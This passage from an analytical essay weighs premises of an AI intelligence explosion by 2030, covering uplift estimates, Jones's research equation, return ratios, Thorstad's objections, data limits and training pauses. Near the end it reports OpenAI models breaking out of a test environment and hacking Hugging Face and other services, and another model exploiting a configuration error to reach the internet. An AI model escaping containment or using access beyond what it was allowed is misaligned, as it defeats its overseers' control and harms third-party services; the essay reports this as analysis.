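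Anthropic's later estimates were higher. Zvi reports the estimate in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 as at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 as about 1.7. A speed-up of at least 1.5 could still be below the threshold, and so could METR's central estimate. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its own contribution was below 2. But the same calculation gives 2.4 at the top of METR's confidence interval.

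METR's numbers therefore don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the line. In a post that Zvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR compares the study with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from more capable models, and concludes that the company appears to have passed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration". In a statement on 5 November, which ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

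Kwa is concerned instead that growth in compute doesn't count towards the threshold. In his example, researcher uplift reaches 3.5 while compute grows eightfold over two years. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then be 5.1 times as fast, with compute contributing a factor of about 2.5 and AI labour a factor of 2. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities has good reason to care about the whole 5.1. But the target claim requires AI to be the main cause, so a year of fivefold progress of this kind would not count.

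### An experiment and a test statement

Whitfill and Wu plan to use randomised trials to estimate σ directly. A developer could randomly assign its research teams to four groups. Two groups would use an older AI model and two the newest one. Within each pair, one group would have its usual compute and the other three times as much. After several months, an outside evaluator would measure how much each team had reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

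A test is informative if it shows whether better AI makes extra compute more or less valuable. Suppose the newest model supplies ten times as much research labour as the older one, and labour and compute have equal weight. The table shows how much tripling compute would then increase research effort.

| σ | With the older AI | With the newest AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
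| 2 | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |

If teams with the newest AI gain more from extra compute than the other teams, labour and compute are complements, and compute will increasingly limit automated research. If they gain less, AI labour can partly replace compute. The experiment would need many teams, because luck greatly affects research results, and the teams would have to avoid sharing their discoveries until it ended. They would also have to run some tests close to full size, because Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ at that scale.

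This statement could test the premise: "In the first six months after a leading developer passes the test for the automation premise, the scores of its best models, including unreleased ones, on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise at least three times as fast as in 2024–2025. An outside evaluator with access to the company's data will attribute most of the acceleration to automated research. If scores rise less than twice as fast, that will count against the premise."

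This test gives no result if no developer automates its research in time. An earlier check could be made when AI leads half of a company's research, up from the 26% that Anthropic reported for August 2026. If AI had less than doubled the pace of progress by then, the premise would look weaker. An interval as wide as METR's 1.5 to 2.8 could not show whether the pace had doubled, so the evaluator would need a longer series of models or better evidence of what caused their improvement.

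## Third premise: returns outrun the rising difficulty of new ideas

The returns premise is that each improvement in AI adds more research capacity than the rising difficulty of new ideas uses up. It concerns whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down after automation has sped it up.

Suppose a new method lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If the next improvement of the same size takes slightly more work than the last, the larger workforce will finish it sooner. If it takes three times as much work, the workforce will need longer. Over many rounds, progress accelerates in the first case and slows in the second.

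### Jones's research equation

The economist Charles Jones published an equation for the growth of technology in 1995, and most recent models of the loop start from it. Ord writes it as:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work it can do with a given amount of compute. Ȧ is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant.

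The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, the same doubling makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a workforce of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency reduces that workforce's percentage growth rate to 71% of its previous value.

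When people do the research, L grows only if the company hires. When AI does it, the amount of labour is compute times efficiency, or L = C × A, so every gain in efficiency also enlarges the workforce. Substituting this into the equation gives:

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, efficiency increases at a rate proportional to efficiency raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Its percentage growth rate rises over time if this exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, that is, when the return ratio λ/β is above 1.

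The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while Eth and Davidson use it for λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.1 in the first sense and 1.2 in the second. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but their values are not otherwise interchangeable.

### How fast is faster than exponential?

In this model, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The table shows the results if the first doubling takes four months.

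| λ − β | Second doubling takes | Doublings in the first 12 months | Time to the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 months | 6.1 | 14 months |
| 0.1 | 3.7 months | 3.2 | 60 months |
| 0 | 4 months | 3 | No asymptote |
| −0.1 | 4.3 months | 2.8 | No asymptote |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. After a year, efficiency has risen about ninefold if λ − β is 0.1 and about sevenfold if it is −0.1. Someone watching the company could easily confuse the two cases, even though growth in the model accelerates without limit in the first and keeps slowing forever in the second.

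The target claim needs much more than this. If software has to supply four and a half orders of magnitude in a year, as in the rough accounting from the 2024 trends, efficiency must double about 15 times in 12 months. With λ − β at 0.1, the first such year would end about 53 months after the start, so the process would have had to begin by mid-2026 to meet the 2030 deadline. With λ − β at 0.5, that year would end about 14 months after the start.

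These times assume a first doubling in four months, which is less than twice as fast as the 2024 trend. If the speed-up premise implied a first doubling in one month, all the times in the table would be a quarter as long, and the asymptote for 0.1 would be 15 months away.

The return ratio doesn't determine the timing either. A λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 give a ratio of 1.2, as do a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.25. But λ − β is 0.1 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, which moves the asymptote from five years away to almost ten. An estimate of the ratio alone can therefore show that growth would accelerate, but not that it would be fast.

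### Generation time

In the case that reaches its asymptote after 14 months, the fifteenth doubling takes less than a day. The equation allows this because it assumes the loop is instantaneous, so a discovery makes the researchers more productive immediately. Ord corrects this by adding the generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes.

Suppose each new model takes three months to build, and four successive models are two, three, four and five times as efficient as their immediate predecessors. Efficiency rises 120-fold in a year, and growth is faster than exponential because the doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.3. But if each model still takes three months to build, efficiency can never become infinite in a finite time, because only a finite number of models can be built before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

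Ord proves that an asymptote requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and gains to add up without limit. Quite small gains are enough if the times shrink quickly, but even very large gains can't compensate for times that shrink too slowly.

Even without delays, growth can be faster than exponential and have no asymptote. Suppose that each automated researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Ord shows that each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last, but efficiency never becomes infinite. The simple equation excludes this possibility because its fixed exponent makes all faster-than-exponential growth lead to an asymptote.

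Generation times differ greatly between loops. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, improving pre-training takes months and improving a harness takes seconds. He doubts that the fastest loops could go far alone, since a system that keeps rewriting its harness without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while automation shortens the generation time, then continue at a high but steady exponential rate once that time stops falling.

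The target claim doesn't need an asymptote, but the generation time still matters. To produce 15 doublings in the year, each generation must be about 13 times as efficient as the last if there are four generations, or 2.4 times if there are twelve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models this delay separately from the strength of the feedback and the rate at which further improvement gets harder. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and later training on checkable tasks.

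### Measuring the ratio

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but past growth rates reveal their ratio. If efficiency has been growing at a steady percentage rate, the growing research effort must have just offset the rising difficulty of new ideas. In the model, this means that λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so:

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

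If research effort in a field doubles every year and efficiency doubles every six months, each doubling of effort brings two doublings of efficiency, a ratio of 2.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its estimate with earlier ones. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho based their estimate on computer chess. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision, Ho and Parker Whitfill used both vision and language models, and Eth and Davidson gave a range based on several fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a rougher calculation.

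| Estimate | Central value | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Chess programs |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Eth and Davidson | None | 1–4 | Several fields |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 1 | None | Language models |
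| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |

Most central values are slightly above 1, and most of the ranges extend below it. The chess result is now mainly of historical interest, since improving a chess program has little in common with training a language model. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is the most favourable to the premise, but even there the low end of the range is barely above 1.

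In the simple model, a ratio just above 1 would bring very little acceleration. At 1.07, λ − β can't exceed 0.07, because λ can't exceed 1. If the first doubling took four months, the asymptote would be more than seven years away at that ratio, but could be a year away at 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's range.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

The numerator of the ratio, the growth rate of efficiency, is especially hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues get their figure of 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year when all kinds of improvement are included. With the same denominator, these estimates would put the ratio between 0.4 and 2.1.

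One of the lowest estimates comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only a factor of 2.6 that doesn't depend on scale.

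If new methods mostly help when developers train larger models, past efficiency growth overstates what better methods could do without more compute, which is a serious problem for an explosion on fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that developers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more compute every year. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different methods, and nobody knows how many they would find.

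The denominator, growth in research inputs, is uncertain too. Tadepalli counts only staff, whose numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. If compute for experiments is also an input and grew 3.3-fold a year, weighting the two equally would lower his ratio from 1.07 to 0.9. If the supply of that compute were fixed and labour had the exponent of 0.55 that Ryan Greenblatt suggested, λ/β would have to exceed 1.8, rather than 1, for growth to accelerate.

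All of these ratios come from past data, but the premise concerns a period after AI has taken over the research. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because weak returns could later become strong, or strong returns weak. He still counts a measured ratio above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

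Cunningham and colleagues describe one way strong returns could fade. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each make up half of a model's running cost, overall efficiency can at most double, as in Amdahl's law. They call the resulting short burst a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

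### Better researchers or more of them

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute supplies on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

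In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the tasks AI can't, which limits progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. The lower of the two returns therefore determines whether growth accelerates.

The figure of 1.07 is his estimate for efficiency. To estimate capability, he combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. He finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people, and he attributes just under half of the horizon's growth to better software. This gives an estimate of 3.45 for capability returns, with a range from 0.6 to 8.2.

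Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and they share its weaknesses. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which he considers a more robust result.

That result depends on how well METR's tasks represent AI research. With his other central values unchanged, capability would become too weak only if the horizon doubled about every 15 months, rather than every 4.3 months as he assumes. Naam reads OpenAI's internal data as showing that the horizon on real research tasks barely increased in the first seven months of 2026, which suggests that this is possible.

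Tadepalli's model also never reaches full automation, and he says that studying a fully automated laboratory would require a different model. The returns premise describes a company close to full automation, where the efficiency condition matters most and people's remaining share of the work matters less.

### The strength of today's loop

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the existing loop could sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from more efficient methods. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

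They put the first quantity at 1. They put the third at 6.5, based on the relationship between compute and ECI scores, measuring capability on a scale where one ECI point is a fixed percentage gain. The loop would then sustain itself if each additional point raised total research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to sustain the loop.

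For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI uplift rose from nothing to the fourfold figure that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, the gain per point was about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

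Naam is more sceptical, estimating that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too. Much of the gap between his estimate and the 9% figure could come from the choice of uplift. If AI had instead multiplied Anthropic's total research effort by 1.7, roughly its effect on the company's progress according to METR's study, the gain over the same 16 points would be only 3.3% per point. The loop would then need to be 4 to 5 times stronger.

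These calculations describe a company where people still do much of the research, so doubling the efficiency of AI adds only modestly to total research effort. If AI did nearly all the research, the same doubling would nearly double the labour available. The loop could therefore be several times too weak to sustain itself today and still become self-sustaining after automation. But automation needn't change the return to research, because it needn't change how quickly ideas get harder to find.

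The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate their own model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Both findings suggest that β is above 0, which makes an explosion less likely than it would be under constant returns. But the premise fails only if β is at least as large as λ, and λ could still be larger than the β they find.

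Other feedback loops may also reinforce the software loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. In a model by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues build on, whether progress accelerates depends on the combined strength of all the loops, so it could accelerate even if software returns were below 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect these wider loops to be slower, so they would help less in meeting a 2030 deadline. An acceleration that came mainly from extra chips also wouldn't satisfy the target claim.

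### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the growth assumptions. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but denies that intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the claim of such growth is extraordinary, so its defenders need many excellent reasons for it, not just a few suggestive considerations.

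His most important reason for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips show the same pattern. As Bloom and colleagues report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

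Thorstad anticipates the reply that artificial researchers might escape this difficulty. He answers that it comes from the problem being studied, not from who is studying it, so new researchers won't remove it. This is right, and it is consistent with Jones's equation, where β stays the same when AI replaces people. But in that equation the workforce can also grow with each discovery, which didn't happen in drug research.

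The history of chips shows that returns can outrun rising difficulty even when research productivity falls sharply. Over the period Thorstad gives, 1971 to 2014, chip density would have doubled about 21 times at one doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is slightly more than four doublings. The return ratio was therefore about 5, even though each doubling of density came to require far more research effort. No explosion followed because denser chips didn't do the research themselves. AI research could have a much lower ratio, as most of the estimates suggest, but the fishing argument shows only that β is above 0.

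Some economists even doubt that ideas are getting harder to find in general. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Fort and colleagues, who used more than four decades of data on American companies. They found that companies get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and are about as good at turning them into growth. The study relies partly on patents, which may not track the value of ideas, and a company can grow by taking customers from its rivals. The findings weaken the claim that ideas are getting harder to find in general, but they don't show that AI research is an exception.

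Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If exponential gains in intelligence require even faster growth in resources, an explosion looks hopeless.

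Ord points out that linear progress in Elo ratings is exponential progress in the odds of winning, which weakens this argument. Thorstad invites defenders of an explosion to supply a measure that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure. Thorstad could reply that better odds at chess don't make a system better at designing AI. The efficiency model avoids this dispute by measuring how much research a given amount of compute can do. It therefore doesn't address Good's question of how much more intelligent each machine would be than the last.

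Thorstad completes his general case with bottlenecks and physical limits, then examines particular defences of an explosion. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but couldn't have done what he did.

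Bostrom's model makes the stronger assumption that improvement becomes easier in proportion to a system's intelligence. In Jones's terms, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the exponent is 2. Bostrom supports this by imagining that AI has doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with the history of chips and software. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since the number of chip researchers increased 18-fold. This objection succeeds against Bostrom's figures, but the more recent estimates avoid it because they divide by the growth of research effort.

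Thorstad grants that falling research productivity may not be a great obstacle to modest advances, but says it becomes one for advances of many orders of magnitude. The target claim, about five years of ordinary progress in one year, falls between the two. His objections are therefore stronger against the superintelligence that Good and Bostrom described than against the target claim.

### A test at fixed compute

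Testing the returns premise requires separating the effect of better methods from the effect of more chips. A developer that had automated its research could give one group of automated researchers a fixed stock of chips and let them use only models trained on those chips. An evaluator would then time successive gains of equal size, such as each halving of the compute needed to complete a fixed set of research tasks to the same standard.

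The test statement could read: "Within a year of passing the test for the automation premise, a leading developer's automated researchers will halve the compute needed for a fixed set of research tasks at least four times without extra chips. The fourth halving will take less time than the first. An outside evaluator will time each halving. It will count against the premise if the fourth halving takes at least as long as the first or doesn't come within the year."

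Four halvings should fit into a year because the premise assumes that progress is already several times faster than in 2024. At three times the 2024 pace, each halving would take about two and a half months. The evaluator should keep the tasks secret so that the researchers can't tailor their methods to them. It should also repeat the measurements on larger models in case the gains depend on scale.

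If λ − β is 0.5, the fourth halving should take 35% as long as the first. At 0.1 it should take 81% as long, and at −0.1 it should take 123% as long. If each timing has a 10% margin of error, the test could easily detect a value of 0.5, but a value of 0.1 might look the same as no acceleration. This limitation is less serious because acceleration that weak would contribute little within a year.

One check could be made before automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Efficiency growth would be the most useful of these figures. In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions for an explosion held in none of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

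## Fourth and fifth premises: the gains reach far and nothing stops them

A self-sustaining loop can still run out of improvements, or produce a system that excels at programming and mathematics but is mediocre at most other work. The reach premise rules out both outcomes, and the continuation premise is that nothing stops the process first.

### How far software can improve

Every task takes some minimum amount of computation, which better methods can't reduce. Nobody knows how far AI software will be from that minimum when AI takes over the research.

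In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as a reference point to estimate how far AI software could improve. People learn many skills from far less data than AI systems need, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. The estimate covers the gap between AI and the brain, plus possible gains beyond the brain's level, and totals 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or roughly 6 to 16 years of progress at the 2024 pace.

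The figure for gains beyond the brain came from interviews in which people guessed how software might improve on the brain and by how much. In a reply to comments on LessWrong, one of the pair calls the estimates of limits "especially speculative" and agrees that the true uncertainty is much larger than the range in their simulations. That author takes this as a reason to put more probability on very dramatic explosions. But a wider range should presumably extend downwards too, which would also make short explosions more likely.

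The brain is an imperfect benchmark for learning efficiency because evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. If some of that history counts as training, people learn less efficiently than they seem to.

In the rough accounting used so far, the target claim requires about four and a half orders of magnitude from software in a year. Even the low end of the range leaves room for that, but the margin is smaller than it looks because returns will probably weaken before software reaches its limit. Progress stops accelerating once the return ratio drops to 1. The table shows how many orders of magnitude software would gain before then if the ratio fell in a straight line from its starting value to zero at the limit.

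| Distance to the limit | Starting ratio of 1.2 | Starting ratio of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 2.7 | 9.3 |

Most published central estimates of the ratio are only slightly above 1. If they are right, progress would start to slow before software had improved by four and a half orders of magnitude, even with the most distant limit in the table. Progress could still be fast enough to satisfy the target claim, but only if the initial speed-up was large.

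An explosion could start even if the limit were nearby. Suppose software can improve only 100-fold after automation and does so at ten times its 2024 pace. It would reach the limit in about five months. New chips would add half an order of magnitude, making the year's total about two and a half years' worth of progress, half of what the target claim requires. In the third month, someone watching the company would see the same acceleration as if the limit were much further away.

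### The slower route through chips

A software limit caps what a fixed amount of compute can do, so more compute can take progress past it. AI researchers who had used up the software gains could improve chip design to get more calculation out of the same factories. They could then expand chip production by building more factories. Both would provide compute for more AI researchers, so this loop could also accelerate.

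The hardware loop would be slower than the software loop because a new chip design is useless until a factory has made it. The silicon wafers from which manufacturers cut chips typically spend months in production, and the finished chips then need a data centre and enough electricity. Expanding production takes longer, since a new factory takes years to build, and Ord estimates that a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades to develop. AI could shorten the design work, but it would have less effect on construction and delivery times.

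Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, gives another reason in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Much of what chipmakers know exists only in their employees' heads. Reed suspects that even if everyone at TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, wore a camera and narrated their work, AI would need months of recordings to begin learning what they know, and that the first attempt would fail.

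If software had already reached its limit, the target claim would require chips to supply all five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times as much computing power, within a year. No plausible expansion of factories could do that by 2030. After 2030, the chip route could still prove Good right.

### The shortage of data

Reed thinks missing data would also slow the automation of AI research. Researchers learn from experience how to design experiments, choose promising ideas and coordinate dozens of projects at once. They have written down little of this, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done. A system with better sample efficiency learns more from a given amount of data, but that doesn't help if the data don't exist. Reed expects these problems to make an intelligence explosion take several years longer, not to prevent it.

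Peter McIntyre sees a similar shortage at Trajectory Labs, the company he runs. It builds environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Some of these environments teach models to resist hidden instructions in the material they read. Building them takes people skilled at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre told Transformer that only a limited number are available to hire. He says companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

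In the same article, Davidson takes the optimistic side. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's driverless cars needed vastly more. Davidson concludes that much better learning algorithms must be possible and expects automated researchers to find one quickly. Like a person, a system with such an algorithm could move from law to medicine without starting again, and it would need only a small sample of human work to confirm that it had learned the new field. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to overcome any remaining shortage.

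The teenager has also spent some sixteen years learning how objects and people move, so 20 hours understates the experience needed. But Davidson's point is that most of that experience is useful for many other tasks too. If he is right about the algorithm, each occupation would require only a little data, even if there were thousands of them. The dispute is therefore about whether automated researchers could invent that algorithm while they were still good mainly at checkable tasks. Reed thinks they would be weakest at finding new approaches of this kind.

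Patel's doubts are narrower. He thinks AI research is easy to check, like mathematics, so he can accept that AI will automate it. But he suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every other field. On his view, the automation premise could be true and the reach premise false, whereas Reed's argument counts against both.

Reed's doubts therefore shouldn't count fully twice. The reach premise assumes that AI has already automated AI research. That would mean AI had acquired skills for which Reed says there is too little data, so his argument should carry less weight here. It would be weakened less if developers had succeeded by collecting huge amounts of data about AI research, because they would have to do the same for every other field.

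### What a model can learn from its own output

If human data are scarce, a model can generate its own. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that training on this output doesn't automatically make the next model better. Let Q be the probabilities that the old model gives to every possible text, and R the new model's probabilities. If the new model trains only to predict the old model's output, its average error is:

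Expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) depends only on the old model. D(Q‖R) measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old one's and is never below zero. The loss is therefore lowest when D is zero, which means that R equals Q and the student is an exact copy of its teacher.

In practice, a new model sees only a finite sample of the old one's output and can lose rare cases. Zenil and colleagues show this with a simple process that draws N samples and uses their frequencies as the next set of probabilities. Each round removes, on average, 1/N of the remaining diversity, defined as the chance that two random outputs differ. With 100 samples a round, about 37% of the original diversity would remain after 100 rounds. Real training uses far larger samples and doesn't work exactly like this, so the figure doesn't predict how fast a language model would deteriorate.

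The copying result assumes that the new model is trained only to imitate the old one and that nothing outside the old model selects or corrects its output. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who wins. A proof checker can reject invalid proofs, and a clock can show which version of a program runs faster. Zenil and colleagues accept that a system can use all three to improve from data it generates.

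The share of outside data doesn't have to stay large either. If it makes up half of the training mix in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on, only 1% of the initial error would remain after 99 rounds in their model. If the share instead fell from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth, and so on, half of the error would remain forever. The remaining error depends on the total correction over all the rounds.

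AI companies already use tests, proof checkers and human judgement to select training data, so the copying result applies to a loop they aren't running. The paper's argument about the system that judges the results is more relevant. A fixed judge is enough for chess, but for broad improvement the judge must improve too. If one family of models produces both the ideas and the verdicts, a rising score may only mean that the models agree with each other more. Experiments, customers and courts can supply independent verdicts, but they are slow, which again makes a broad explosion within a year hard to achieve.

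Zenil and colleagues conclude that self-improvement and a singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", meaning the building and testing of explicit structures such as programs, equations and causal models. Their definition includes neural networks that do this, and they say the developers of Fable and Astra already use such methods. Their condition is therefore much easier to satisfy than one that ruled out language models, and leading companies may already partly satisfy it.

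So far the gains look uneven. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten a machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same post describes AI as "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one reader's judgement, and models might improve at writing later, but we would expect this unevenness if skill at checkable tasks carries over only weakly to other tasks.

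### A test statement for the reach premise

A capability index might not reveal a narrow explosion, so a test of this premise also needs tasks whose results take time to judge. For example, an evaluator could judge a course plan by the pupils' later exam results, or a maintenance schedule by the number of breakdowns that follow.

The statement could read: "Fifteen months after a leading developer passes the test for the automation premise, better software will have reduced the compute needed for a fixed set of research tasks at least 30,000-fold. The developer's best system will also do at least as well as experienced professionals on half of 200 assignments. The assignments will come from ten or more occupations, and their results will take at least three months to judge. An outside evaluator will choose the tasks and assignments. It will count against the premise if efficiency levels off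 below a hundredfold gain, or if the system matches the professionals on fewer than a quarter of the assignments."

With 200 assignments, chance would typically move the result by about 3.5 percentage points, so a half would be easy to distinguish from a quarter. A limit would be harder to distinguish from slow progress. If research effort kept growing but each halving of the compute took much longer than the last, a limit would be the more likely explanation.

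Evaluators could test Davidson's claim about learning before any company automates its research. They could give each new model the same 20 hours' worth of examples from an unfamiliar job and measure how well it then did the work. If successive models became much better at mathematics but no better at learning new jobs, Reed's and Patel's doubts would look stronger.

### What could interrupt the process

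A short delay in 2027 might not affect the target claim, but the same delay could be decisive if AI automated the research just before the end of 2029. The table lists the main possible interruptions.

| Interruption | What it could stop | What might continue |
|---|---|---|
| A company's decision | That company's training | Research at its rivals |
| A national law | Developers in that country | Research abroad |
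| A treaty | Research in the countries that comply | Secret research and research in other countries |
| A cut in chip supplies | Growth in compute | Software research on existing chips |
| War | Data centres, power supplies and chip factories | Research that governments consider a military priority |

The target claim holds if even one developer succeeds, so a company that stops alone may only fall behind. A disruption to the chip supply would also be slow to stop a software loop. If no new chips arrived for a year, software would have to provide all five orders of magnitude instead of four and a half.

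### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026, although neither stopped all of its research. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then suspended some training but continued smaller-scale work. The suspension covered reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In an August statement, OpenAI said that its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

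In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

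Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an incident. On 30 November it announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for part of the delay.

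Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. It adds that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October document for investors. It still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk.

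Pauses this short would do little to stop an explosion. If progress stopped for 11 days during the crucial twelve months, it would have to average 5.2 times the old pace, instead of 5 times, on the other days. A six-week stop would raise the requirement to 5.7 times and a six-month stop to 10. The actual pauses slowed progress less than a complete stop would have because other research continued.

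They do show that companies will interrupt valuable work when their models escape control. If automated research makes such incidents more frequent or more serious, companies will have more reason to stop than they had in 2026. They will also have more to lose by stopping, since a few weeks' lead is worth more when progress is faster. The likelihood of longer pauses may therefore depend on whether companies can make their rivals stop too.

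### Calls for a slower pace

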